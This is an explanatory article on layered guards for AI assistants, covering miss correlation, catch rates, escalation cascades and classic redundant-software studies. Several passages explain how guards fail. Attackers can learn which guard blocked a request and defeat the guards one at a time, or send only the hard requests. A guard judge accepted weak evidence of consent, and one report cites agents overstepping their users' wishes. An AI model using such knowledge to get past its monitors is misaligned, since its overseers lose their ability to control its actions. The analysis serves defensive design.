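# Chained guard agents: does a later checker catch the harmful requests an earlier one missed?

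## How a chain of guards works and what a later guard can catch

Companies that offer AI assistants usually place several guards between a user's request and a harmful result. A guard is any component that screens a request, a model's answer or a proposed action and can block it. One guard may check the user's message before the model reads it, and another may check the reply before the user sees it. The earlier guard is called the upstream guard, and the later one is the downstream guard. Developers add the downstream guard because they assume it will stop much of the harmful content that the upstream guard misses.

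Guards exist largely because of two techniques, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the model processes so that the model follows them instead of its proper instructions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, distinguish direct injection, where the instructions openly override the system's own, from indirect injection, where they are in outside material such as a web page. The software developer Simon Willison worries more about planted instructions than about accidents caused by AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a command line.

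### Where the idea comes from

Defence in depth, the usual name for layered protection, is a military term. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock describes how the French and German armies of the First World War built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to keep an enemy from breaking through. Engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors borrowed the language during the Second World War. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and, as a last resort, a device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The Atomic Energy Commission argued in a 1957 report, quoted by the NRC (2016), that the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if two further lines of defence also failed.

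That argument depends on the further lines holding when the core fails. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels of protection, from conservative design to off-site emergency response, each taking effect when the level before it fails. The report calls the independence of the levels a key element and warns that a fire, flood or earthquake could impair several levels at once.

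The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), who in *Human error* compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns against assuming that the holes are independent and gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Haste in an emergency can defeat three checks at once, because a technician may mislabel the X-ray, nobody may mark the patient's skin, and the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room.

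Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, also notes that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. This suits hospitals better than AI systems, where an attacker can search for a spot where the holes already line up. The International AI Safety Report nevertheless includes a Swiss cheese diagram to illustrate how several layers can compensate for flaws in any one of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

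### One request and four checks

Suppose a user asks an assistant with email access to write a message in a bank's name and send it to a list of people. The user says this is a training exercise for the bank's staff.

The input guard reads the request before the model answers, so it has to predict the likely output from the user's wording, including any cover story. In an agent, it may also read tool results and stored memory. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists both among the things that input guards check, because outside data can carry an attack into the system. A guard that reads only the user's message never receives an indirect injection, because the injection arrives in that outside data.

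The next guard, in the middle of the chain, is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. The model has access to more context than any other stage: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents it has opened. The attacker also targets the model directly, and an injection that takes control of it disables this guard.

If the model complies, the output guard reads the finished draft. The cover story matters less here because the draft asks for passwords in plain words. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, relies on this property, so its output guard may block a response that breaks policy even after an attack has influenced the agent. Output guards take more time and computing than input guards because they have to wait for the model and then process more text. They can also miss harm that lies outside the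 text. For example, a polite notice from a bank may be harmless as a draft but become fraudulent when it is sent to a stranger.

The check on tool calls receives the action itself, here the command to send and its list of recipients. Addresses outside the bank would contradict the story about staff training, and they might not appear in the request or the draft. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for intercepting agents' actions, explains why a guard built to moderate text is a poor substitute for this check. Llama Guard, a widely used model for screening conversations, classifies a command that erases a disk by the words around it, without accounting for the fact that the command can't be undone. Training data adds to the problem, since developers trained Llama Guard and three other well-known guards on chat-style text and not on the content that tools return (*AgentRedBench*,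 2026).

Developers can place guards at more points. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for single-agent and multi-agent systems, intercepts user inputs, the registration of new tools, tool calls, tool results and the agent's responses. Developers can also deliberately divide the work between guards. Hossain and colleagues list nine capabilities across the guard before their model and the guard after it. The guards share only two of these, which are blocking attempts to delegate tasks or manipulate tools, and consulting a shared store of policies.

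Withholding information is another way to make two guards differ. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which an AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the guard into a bad decision, and removes tool results so that instructions planted in a file never reach the guard. But without this information, the guard cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it when the agent cancels a job by its number.

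### What guards are made of

The simplest guard is a rule layer, which matches hand-written patterns and uses no language model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a rule layer of 174 patterns on agents' actions. Such rules run in well under a millisecond, and an attacker can't change their result by arguing, but one who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

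A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Some classifiers use little more than word frequencies, while others are language models fine-tuned for the task, and the two kinds have quite different weaknesses. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several classifiers. LightGBM, working from word frequencies, caught 94.2% of jailbreaks disguised with altered spellings and invisible characters, but only 26.0% of jailbreaks from sources not in its training data. A fine-tuned version of Gemma, a small language model from Google, caught 55.7% of the disguised attacks and 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. Neither guard did better on both kinds of attack, and a single accuracy figure for either would not show this.

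An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to decide whether a request, answer or action is allowed. The guard in Anthropic's auto mode works as an AI judge, although Anthropic calls it a classifier. It is a general model that receives a written policy with more than twenty default rules for blocking, and users can adapt parts of the policy to their own environment. A judge can weigh context that no pattern captures, such as whether "clean up my branches" authorises the agent to delete a whole batch of them. But it can also weigh that context badly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent.

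A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Majhi and colleagues cite earlier work that fitted a simple statistical classifier to the intermediate states of trimmed-down language models. Guards that read only the surface text have no access to these activations. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) argues for defences inside the model because guards at its edges either make it less useful or remain open to manipulation. Anthropic uses the word "probe" more loosely for auto mode's prompt-injection scanner, which it does not describe as reading activations. That scanner only adds a warning to suspect material and does not block anything.

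### Veto chains and escalation cascades

Two systems with the same guards may protect very differently, depending on which requests reach each guard. In a veto chain, the guards stand in series and each can block a request. As Yang notes, a harmful request gets through only if every guard misses it, whereas a single guard can cause a false alarm. An extra guard cannot undo another guard's block, but it can block harmless requests.

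To save money, an escalation cascade has a cheap guard check every request and pass only some of them to a stronger guard. If the cheap guard clears a harmful request as safe, the stronger guard can't catch the mistake because it never receives the request.

Majhi and colleagues built a cascade of this type and measured how many attacks got through. A rule layer comes first, then LightGBM, then Mamba-130M, a compact neural network. LightGBM gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. It allows the prompt below 0.35, blocks it above 0.65, and escalates it to Mamba in between. The design relies on the assumption that a weak guard will be unsure about the cases it gets wrong. This assumption mostly failed on 3,196 attacks from unfamiliar sources. LightGBM labelled 2,307 of them (72.2%) harmless, and escalation to Mamba recovered only 397 of these because LightGBM was too confident about most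 of the others to pass them on. About 1,910 attacks got through the full cascade. Mamba alone caught 97.5% of the same attacks and missed about 80, so a veto chain that included Mamba could have missed no more than about 80.

The comparison makes the veto chain look better than it should in one respect, because the test set held only 100 harmless prompts. Mamba's reported accuracy and catch rate imply that it flagged roughly 40 of them. A company that let Mamba veto any request might find that many false refusals (harmless requests that the system blocks) intolerable. Where unfamiliar attacks are common, the researchers suggest widening the band of scores that triggers escalation, which sends more traffic to the stronger guard at a higher cost.

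In auto mode, Anthropic uses a cascade that runs the other way. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, allows or flags each action. If it flags one, the same model looks again, this time reasoning step by step, and may release the action. The second look can therefore clear false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the false alarm rate fell from 8.5% for the filter alone to 0.4% for the full pipeline. But the second look also weakened protection, because it released some actions the filter had rightly flagged. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. That is a small sample, but the miss rate also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

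Requests can also bypass a guard before a cascade begins. In auto mode, fixed rules allow file reads, searches and edits inside the user's project without consulting the AI judge. When a user switches auto mode on, Anthropic cancels any blanket permission the user had given for running code, because otherwise the judge would never receive the commands that could do the most damage. Human review is also limited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, explains that the system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the judge approves a dangerous action in a session with few blocks, no person reviews it.

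### The conditional catch rate

When a downstream guard receives what the upstream guard let through, its value depends on its conditional catch rate, which is the share of the missed harmful requests that it blocks. Developers usually publish instead the share of all harmful requests in a test set that a guard catches when it works alone.

A guard's published catch rate does not determine how many of the requests missed by an earlier guard it will catch. Suppose two guards each catch 900 of the same 1,000 harmful requests. The upstream guard lets 100 through. If the downstream guard misses the same 100, it catches none of what arrives, and the chain is no safer than a single guard. If it misses a different 100, it catches everything that arrives. Two guards with 90% catch rates could produce either result or anything in between. Most requests in a test of one guard are ones the other would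 have stopped anyway, and catching those adds nothing to the chain.

The later guard's catch rate also depends on the order of the guards. Suppose that guard A misses 100 of the 1,000 requests and guard B misses 200, including 50 that A also misses. If B comes second, it catches 50 of the 100 requests that reach it, or 50%, while if A comes second, it catches 150 of 200, or 75%. The same 50 requests get through in either order. When the later guard checks the model's output, refusals can also distort the rate. A refusal gives the output guard nothing harmful to block, so counting it as a catch overstates how much the guard caught.

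Yang found that a real guard's accuracy can overstate or understate what it adds to a chain. Additional rules for cloud services cut a rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no harmful actions that both the original rules and a trio of AI judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, yet it caught a total of nine that the judges had missed across four different trios. Nine is a small number, but the blocklist still added more than the extra rules, which would have ranked higher on accuracy alone.

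Outsiders cannot work out the conditional catch rate for many deployed chains. Anthropic argues that an injection must evade auto mode's scanner and then produce an action that the AI judge approves, and that passing both is much harder than passing either one. The argument has some force because the judge never reads the planted text, but the company's account doesn't give the number of injections that got past the scanner and reached the judge.

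## The mathematics of two guards that miss the same requests

The share of harmful requests that gets past two guards depends on each guard's miss rate and on the correlation between their misses. If the misses are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one guard gives no information about whether the other will miss the same request, this share is the product of the two miss rates. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful requests would then miss 1% together. People often multiply the rates this way without accounting for correlation. Early advocates of redundant software hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, and most of the mathematics below comes from researchers who examined whether they do.

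### The joint miss rate

Suppose a tester gives two guards the same harmful requests and records a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each block. A guard's average score is its miss rate, p₁ for the upstream guard and p₂ for the downstream guard. The product of the two scores for a request is 1 only if both guards missed it, so the average product is the joint miss rate.

The covariance of the two scores is this average product minus p₁p₂. Scores of 0 and 1 with an average of p have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the miss correlation φ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging these definitions gives:

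joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to guards against jailbreaks. The formula is exact, and the multiplication shortcut is the special case where φ is 0.

If two guards each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful requests, the upstream guard lets 100 through. When φ is 0, the joint miss rate is 1%, so the downstream guard catches 90 of those 100 and ten get past both guards. When φ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.6%. The downstream guard then catches only 54 of the 100 and 46 get past both, although it would still miss only 10% of the full 1,000.

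When the two miss rates are equal, the second guard's catch rate on requests the first missed is its ordinary catch rate multiplied by (1 − φ). Here that is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. A modest correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when misses are rare. If two guards each miss 1% of harmful requests, a φ of 0.4 gives a joint miss rate of about 0.41%, roughly forty times the product of their miss rates. For the guards that miss 10%, the joint miss rate is less than five times the product.

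### Why φ cannot always reach 1

The correlation φ between two guards' scores can be 1 only if the scores match on every request, which is impossible if one guard misses more than the other. Suppose the upstream guard misses 50 of 1,000 requests and the downstream guard misses 200, including the same 50. The downstream guard catches none of the 50 requests that reach it, but φ is only 0.46 because the scores differ on the other 150.

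When p₁ is no larger than p₂, φ can be at most √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). Yang therefore reports both φ and its share of this maximum. Without the adjustment, a reader could mistake the complete overlap behind a φ of 0.46 for a moderate one. φ also has a lower limit, because the joint miss rate cannot fall below zero. For two guards that each miss 10%, that limit is about −0.11.

The formula also requires both guards to judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a chain can violate this condition, because a guard that alters the prompt changes what the next guard receives. Testers also violate it if they write a separate attack for each guard. They may learn that both guards are vulnerable to requests for the same harmful content, but not whether any single prompt gets past both.

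### Hard cases make separately built guards fail together

Having different teams build guards without consulting each other is not enough to make the guards' misses independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for programs that several teams write to the same specification so that one program's error need not become the whole system's error. Its model allows some inputs to be harder than others, and this alone makes the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

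In terms of guards, imagine a large population of guards that developers might have built for the same job. The difficulty of a request is the share of that population that would miss it. Pick two guards at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a request with difficulty θ, the chance that both miss is θ², so for any particular request the two are independent. But the joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all requests, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

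joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Unless every request is equally hard, the variance is positive, so multiplying miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate of a randomly chosen pair of guards.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins that are always tossed under the same condition. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because tails on one coin is slight evidence that the condition favours tails. In the same way, a miss by the upstream guard is evidence that the request is a hard one.

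The effect can be far larger than one percentage point. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy, with a 2% chance that a guard misses each one, and 10% are hard, with an 82% chance. Each guard's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%, or 10%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the upstream guard misses on average 18 of the 900 easy ones and 82 of the 100 hard ones. The downstream guard catches nearly all of those 18 but misses about 67 (82%) of the 82 hard ones. The joint miss rate is therefore 6.8%, compared with the 1% we would get by multiplying the two guards' overall miss rates. The downstream guard catches only about 32 of the 100 harmful requests it receives because most of them are hard.

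In this example φ is 0.64 across all requests, but the guards' misses are uncorrelated within the easy requests and within the hard ones. The correlation comes entirely from mixing easy and hard requests in the test, and it can arise even if the guards share no code, training data or developer. A high φ therefore doesn't prove that two guards have a common flaw.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with much lower failure rates. A program faces five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of its use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time, and a randomly chosen pair fails together 0.37% of the time. That is about 110 times the 0.003% found by multiplying the single-version rate by itself. Low failure rates therefore don't show that versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee also make this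 point, showing that the variance of difficulty determines the departure from independence, however small the average difficulty.

### More guards, votes and shared improvements

When requests vary in difficulty, later guards catch a smaller share of the requests that reach them. In the example with easy and hard requests, a third guard from the same population catches 18% of what reaches it, cutting the number that get through from about 68 to 55. Almost all the remaining requests are hard, so each later guard also catches about 18%. A developer would need twelve guards in all to reach the 1% joint miss rate that multiplying the individual miss rates gives for two.

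Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap for programs that decide by majority vote. In one of their hypothetical cases, each program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the designer wants the system to fail less than once in a billion runs. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen would be needed with the pattern of difficulty they assumed.

Majority voting can also raise the miss rate on hard requests, which adding a guard to a veto chain cannot do if that guard only reads and blocks requests. If three guards vote on a request that each has an 82% chance of missing, the majority misses it 91% of the time. Across the whole example, three voting guards miss 9.3% of harmful requests, only slightly fewer than the 10% that one guard misses, while the same three guards in a veto chain miss 5.5%. A developer who lets several AI judges vote to reduce false refusals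 gives up much of the protection of separate vetoes.

Improving each guard may barely lower the pair's joint miss rate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this problem in software, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. Suppose developers repair both guards in the example so that they never miss an easy request but miss hard requests as often as before. Each guard's miss rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, but the joint miss rate falls only from 6.76% to 6.72%, and φ rises to about 0.8. In a real case of this kind, Yang's additional cloud rules improved the rule layer but caught nothing that the AI judges had missed.

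Eckhardt and Lee's result describes the average over all the pairs a developer might draw, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. To estimate a request's difficulty directly, a tester would need to run many separately developed guards on it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a pair's reliability has to be measured and can't be derived from the fact that two teams worked separately. Their evidence includes a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

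### Guards that find different requests hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same requests are hard for both guards. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They considered developers who deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes:

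joint miss rate = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the requests that are hard for guard A tend to be easy for guard B, and the pair then misses fewer requests than it would if the guards' misses were independent.

Suppose that half of all harmful requests hide their purpose behind odd spellings and half behind an innocent story. Guard A misses 2% of the odd spellings and 18% of the stories, while guard B misses 18% of the odd spellings and 2% of the stories. Each misses 10% overall, and multiplying those overall rates would predict that 10 in 1,000 harmful requests get past both. But for either kind of request, the chance that both guards miss it is 2% × 18%, or 0.36%, so fewer than 4 in 1,000 get through. If both guards had guard A's miss rates, about 16 in 1,000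 would get through.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They conclude instead that a pair mixing two methods should do better than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts if the methods have different patterns of difficulty and the versions are equally reliable individually. With three methods available for a system of five versions, any one of which can prevent a failure, the best arrangement spreads the versions as evenly as possible, with two versions from each of two methods and one from the third. For guards, this favours combining a rule layer, an AI judge and a probe over using three AI judges, if their individual miss rates are similar.

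That last condition matters because different methods seldom produce equally good guards. A downstream guard may be weak on different requests from the upstream guard and still miss so many that a second copy of the better type would have helped more. Two mediocre guards with different weaknesses may also catch more harmful requests together than two guards that are each better alone. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this reasoning to network intrusion detection systems and warn buyers against simply choosing the two best detectors.

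They advise measuring each detector separately for each type of attack. Difficulty should vary less within a type, so multiplying the detectors' miss rates is safer there than across all attacks together. They also give a bound that doesn't assume independence: for each type, a pair can miss no more attacks than its better detector misses alone.

Majhi and colleagues' published miss rates for two classifiers are enough for this calculation to show that the two complement each other. LightGBM missed 5.8% of disguised jailbreaks and 74.0% of those from unfamiliar sources, while the fine-tuned Gemma missed 44.3% and 33.5%. If half of all attacks were of each kind, each classifier alone would miss 39% to 40%. The pair would miss at most the average of 5.8% and 33.5%, or just under 20%. If the two missed independently within each kind, the pair would miss about 13.7%, less than the 15.5% given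 by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Littlewood and Strigini call deliberately using such knowledge "tailored diversity". In defence in depth, it means choosing each later layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. A developer following this rule would study which harmful requests the upstream guard misses before building the downstream guard.

### Counting layers

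A joint miss rate mixes two things, the quality of the individual guards and the overlap between their misses. To separate them, Yang defines the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent guards, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate the tester observed:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product. In the example with a φ of 0.4, n is ln(0.046) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3, so the company's two guards give as much protection as about 1.3 independent ones. The table gives n for the examples above, all with two guards that each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful requests.

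| How the misses overlap | φ | Requests past both guards | Conditional catch rate | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite weaknesses | −0.07 | 4 | 96% | 2.4 |
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 90% | 2.0 |
| Moderate correlation | 0.4 | 46 | 54% | 1.3 |
| Shared hard requests | 0.64 | 68 | 32% | 1.2 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 100 | 0% | 1.0 |

If the miss rates differ, n cannot fall as low as 1, because the chain never misses more than its best guard, whose miss rate is below the geometric mean. Yang therefore reports a floor next to each value, equal to ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate). For guards that miss 5% and 20%, the geometric mean is 10% and the floor is 1.3. An n of 1.3 means that the weaker guard in this pair adds nothing, whereas it would mean partial overlap if both guards missed 10%. If the miss rates are far enough apart, n carries almost no information. For guards that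 miss 10% and 80%, n lies between 1.8 for complete overlap and 2 for independence.

A high n does not mean good protection either. Two independent guards that each miss 90% of harmful requests count as two full layers, but 81% of the requests get past both.

Reliability engineers usually measure overlap with an older statistic, the beta factor. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines it as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from a common cause, such as vibration, contamination or poor maintenance. The remaining failures count as random and independent. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of events in which one cause makes several components fail.

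Suppose two guards each miss 10% of requests and the beta factor is 0.4. The common cause then makes both guards miss the same 4% of requests. Each guard also misses 6% independently, and these misses coincide on 0.36% of requests. The total joint miss rate is about 4.4%, close to the result for a φ of 0.4. The two approaches differ when there are more than two guards. If the common cause disables every guard at once, a third guard lowers the joint miss rate only to about 4.0%, and adding more guards cannot bring it below 4%.

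The beta factor suits failures like a power cut that takes down every guard on a server. It is less suited to difficult requests, which raise each guard's chance of a miss without making it certain, and it cannot represent guards with opposite weaknesses. Yang notes that more overlap raises the beta factor and lowers n, the number of equivalent layers.

### False refusals add up

Any guard in a veto chain can refuse a request, so the share of harmless requests that a two-guard chain refuses is the sum of the guards' separate false refusal rates, minus the share that both would refuse. If each guard wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, the chain refuses between 5%, if the guards make the same mistakes, and 10%, if their mistakes never overlap. If their mistakes are independent, it refuses 9.75%.

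Overlap in the guards' errors therefore lets more harmful requests through but reduces the number of harmless ones refused. Ideally, two guards would miss different harmful requests but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. Making the guards as different as possible reduces joint misses but probably causes more refusals of harmless requests.

A second guard can refuse many more harmless requests than it stops harmful ones, because most users ask for nothing harmful. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and two guards each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 5% of harmless ones. If φ for misses is 0.4 and the false alarms are independent, the second guard stops 54 more harmful requests and refuses about 47,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 900 for each catch. A company may accept that ratio where a single success could help someone build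 a weapon, but is unlikely to accept it for mild insults. The company can also make the guard more lenient, but the guard will then miss more harmful requests.

Even the upper limit of 10% holds only if neither guard changes what the other receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a false refusal rate of 60% for a stack of seven guards from measurements of each guard alone, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%. One possible reason is that the stack includes guards that alter the prompt, which can make the model or a later guard refuse a request it would otherwise have accepted.

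### What an attacker has to do

Multiplying the guards' miss rates can also mislead a developer who is estimating how much work a chain creates for an attacker. Suppose that each of two guards independently misses one in 100 variations of an attack. An attacker who submits variations at random, and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about 10,000 attempts on average. But the attacker may be able to tell which guard blocked an attempt, and to change the part that guard blocked without changing the part that got past the other. Then the attacker needs about 100 attempts to get past the upstream guard and another 100 to get past the downstream guard, so the attempts add up to about 200 instead of multiplying to 10,000.

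Similarly, a combination lock with two 100-position dials has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 200 tries. A chain is closer to a lock without the click, where the thief may have to try all 10,000, if it returns the same refusal whichever guard acted and its guards all judge the same features of a request. If one trick defeats both guards, the attacker's work can also be less than the sum of the work needed to defeat each guard separately.

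Littlewood and Strigini describe this range for a group of redundant internet servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all of them takes roughly the effort of breaking into one, multiplied by the number of servers. If all the servers share a software defect that opens a back door, an attacker who has found it can break into the rest with almost no extra effort. Running different software on each server guards against this danger in a way that placing the servers in different cities does not.

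Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities against some security specialists, who object that attackers act deliberately, not at random. They argue that the defender still doesn't know what the next attack will be, and that probability is the right tool for such uncertainty. They accept that the situation changes after an intruder finds a hole, because others may then exploit it intensively until someone repairs it. A value of φ therefore describes two guards facing a particular mix of requests, which the attacker can change.

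φ and n can be badly misleading, as the example with easy and hard requests shows. If attackers learn to send only the hard requests, each guard misses 82% of them and 67% get past both. Every request is now equally difficult, so φ falls from 0.64 to 0 and n rises from 1.2 to 2. The joint miss rate is ten times what it was, even though the guards are now perfectly independent by both measures.

### When another guard is worth adding

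The arguments above make a reasonable case against long chains. Further guards may catch little because the remaining requests are hard for all of them. A capable attacker can also defeat the guards one at a time, and each guard can refuse additional harmless requests. The money might be better spent on making one guard very strong.

Alotaibi and Ahmed answer that correlation shrinks the benefit of another guard without removing it. The reduction in successful attacks equals the upstream guard's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the downstream guard catches. Whatever the value of φ, this is above zero if the downstream guard blocks any harmful request that the upstream guard misses. With a φ of 0.4, the downstream guard still prevents 54 successful attacks per 1,000 harmful requests, more than half of those that would otherwise occur.

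This reply shows that a second guard is better than none, at least where it only blocks requests and its false refusals are tolerable, but not that it is the best use of the money. If the same budget could instead halve the upstream guard's miss rate, from 10% to 5%, that would prevent 50 successes per 1,000. This is slightly fewer than the downstream guard prevents with a φ of 0.4, but well above the 32 it prevents when both guards struggle with the same hard requests. Littlewood and colleagues make a point in favour of the second component. Testing tends to expose a program's most frequent faults first, so each further improvement to a single program costs more and achieves less.

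## What redundant software and antivirus engines showed about independence

Long before language models had guards, engineers had to decide how far to trust one program to make up for another's errors. N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs, borrows its idea from hardware, where parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, notes that the same benefit does not follow automatically for software, where failures come from design faults.

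Some early systems used two programs in a way that resembles a veto chain. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red if their results differed. Either program could stop a train, so a dangerous error got through only if both programs made it.

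### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested how often separately written programs fail together. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program in Pascal. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide, from fifteen conditions, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

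The researchers ran every program on a million random inputs, compared its 241 results for each input with those of a reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Even if the programs failed independently, two or more would sometimes fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate to calculate the chance of this. Their calculation implies about 127 such inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. The observed count was 100.5 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence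 at the 99% level.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. Version 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs, but it failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 got wrong, so it would have been useless as a check on version 8. In the other order, version 8 would have corrected 613 of version 20's 936 failures. Versions 6 and 22 shared 15 failures, only slightly more than the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

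In the published counts, a program failed on about 700 inputs and its partner also failed on 13 of those, averaged over all 351 possible pairs. Independent failures would have overlapped on fewer than one input, so the actual overlap was about 36 times as large as independence would produce. Yet the partner was still right on 98% of the inputs where the first program failed, and the corresponding φ is only about 0.02.

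### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that the students had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. Another critic, Mark Joseph, called 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already done their own testing, and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was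 fit for the experiment. They also cited Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

The critics also had a rival result from a later UCLA experiment, in which teams wrote six versions of a program in six languages. Only one pair of faults among the 82 removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA researchers had counted matching faults and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with the same fault may not fail on the same inputs. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, four of the 27 programmers made the same mistake, comparing the cosines of angles rather than the angles. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but there were only eight inputs on which it made more than one program fail. *Analysis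 of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also found apparently different logical errors that produced correlated failures, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the problem. Two guards could likewise miss the same request for unrelated reasons, and comparing their designs would not reveal it.

Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu considered Knight and Leveson's task too small to allow much diversity, since its specification ran to six pages and theirs to 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. This answers the point about diversity well, but the experiment still covered only one small program, as Knight and Leveson had said in their original paper. Using students was also a limitation, though all the university experiments shared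 it. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a student who had none.

The NASA study gave the strongest support to Knight and Leveson. Its researchers tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. A better development process might still reduce the overlap in failures, but the critics had no controlled experiment showing this.

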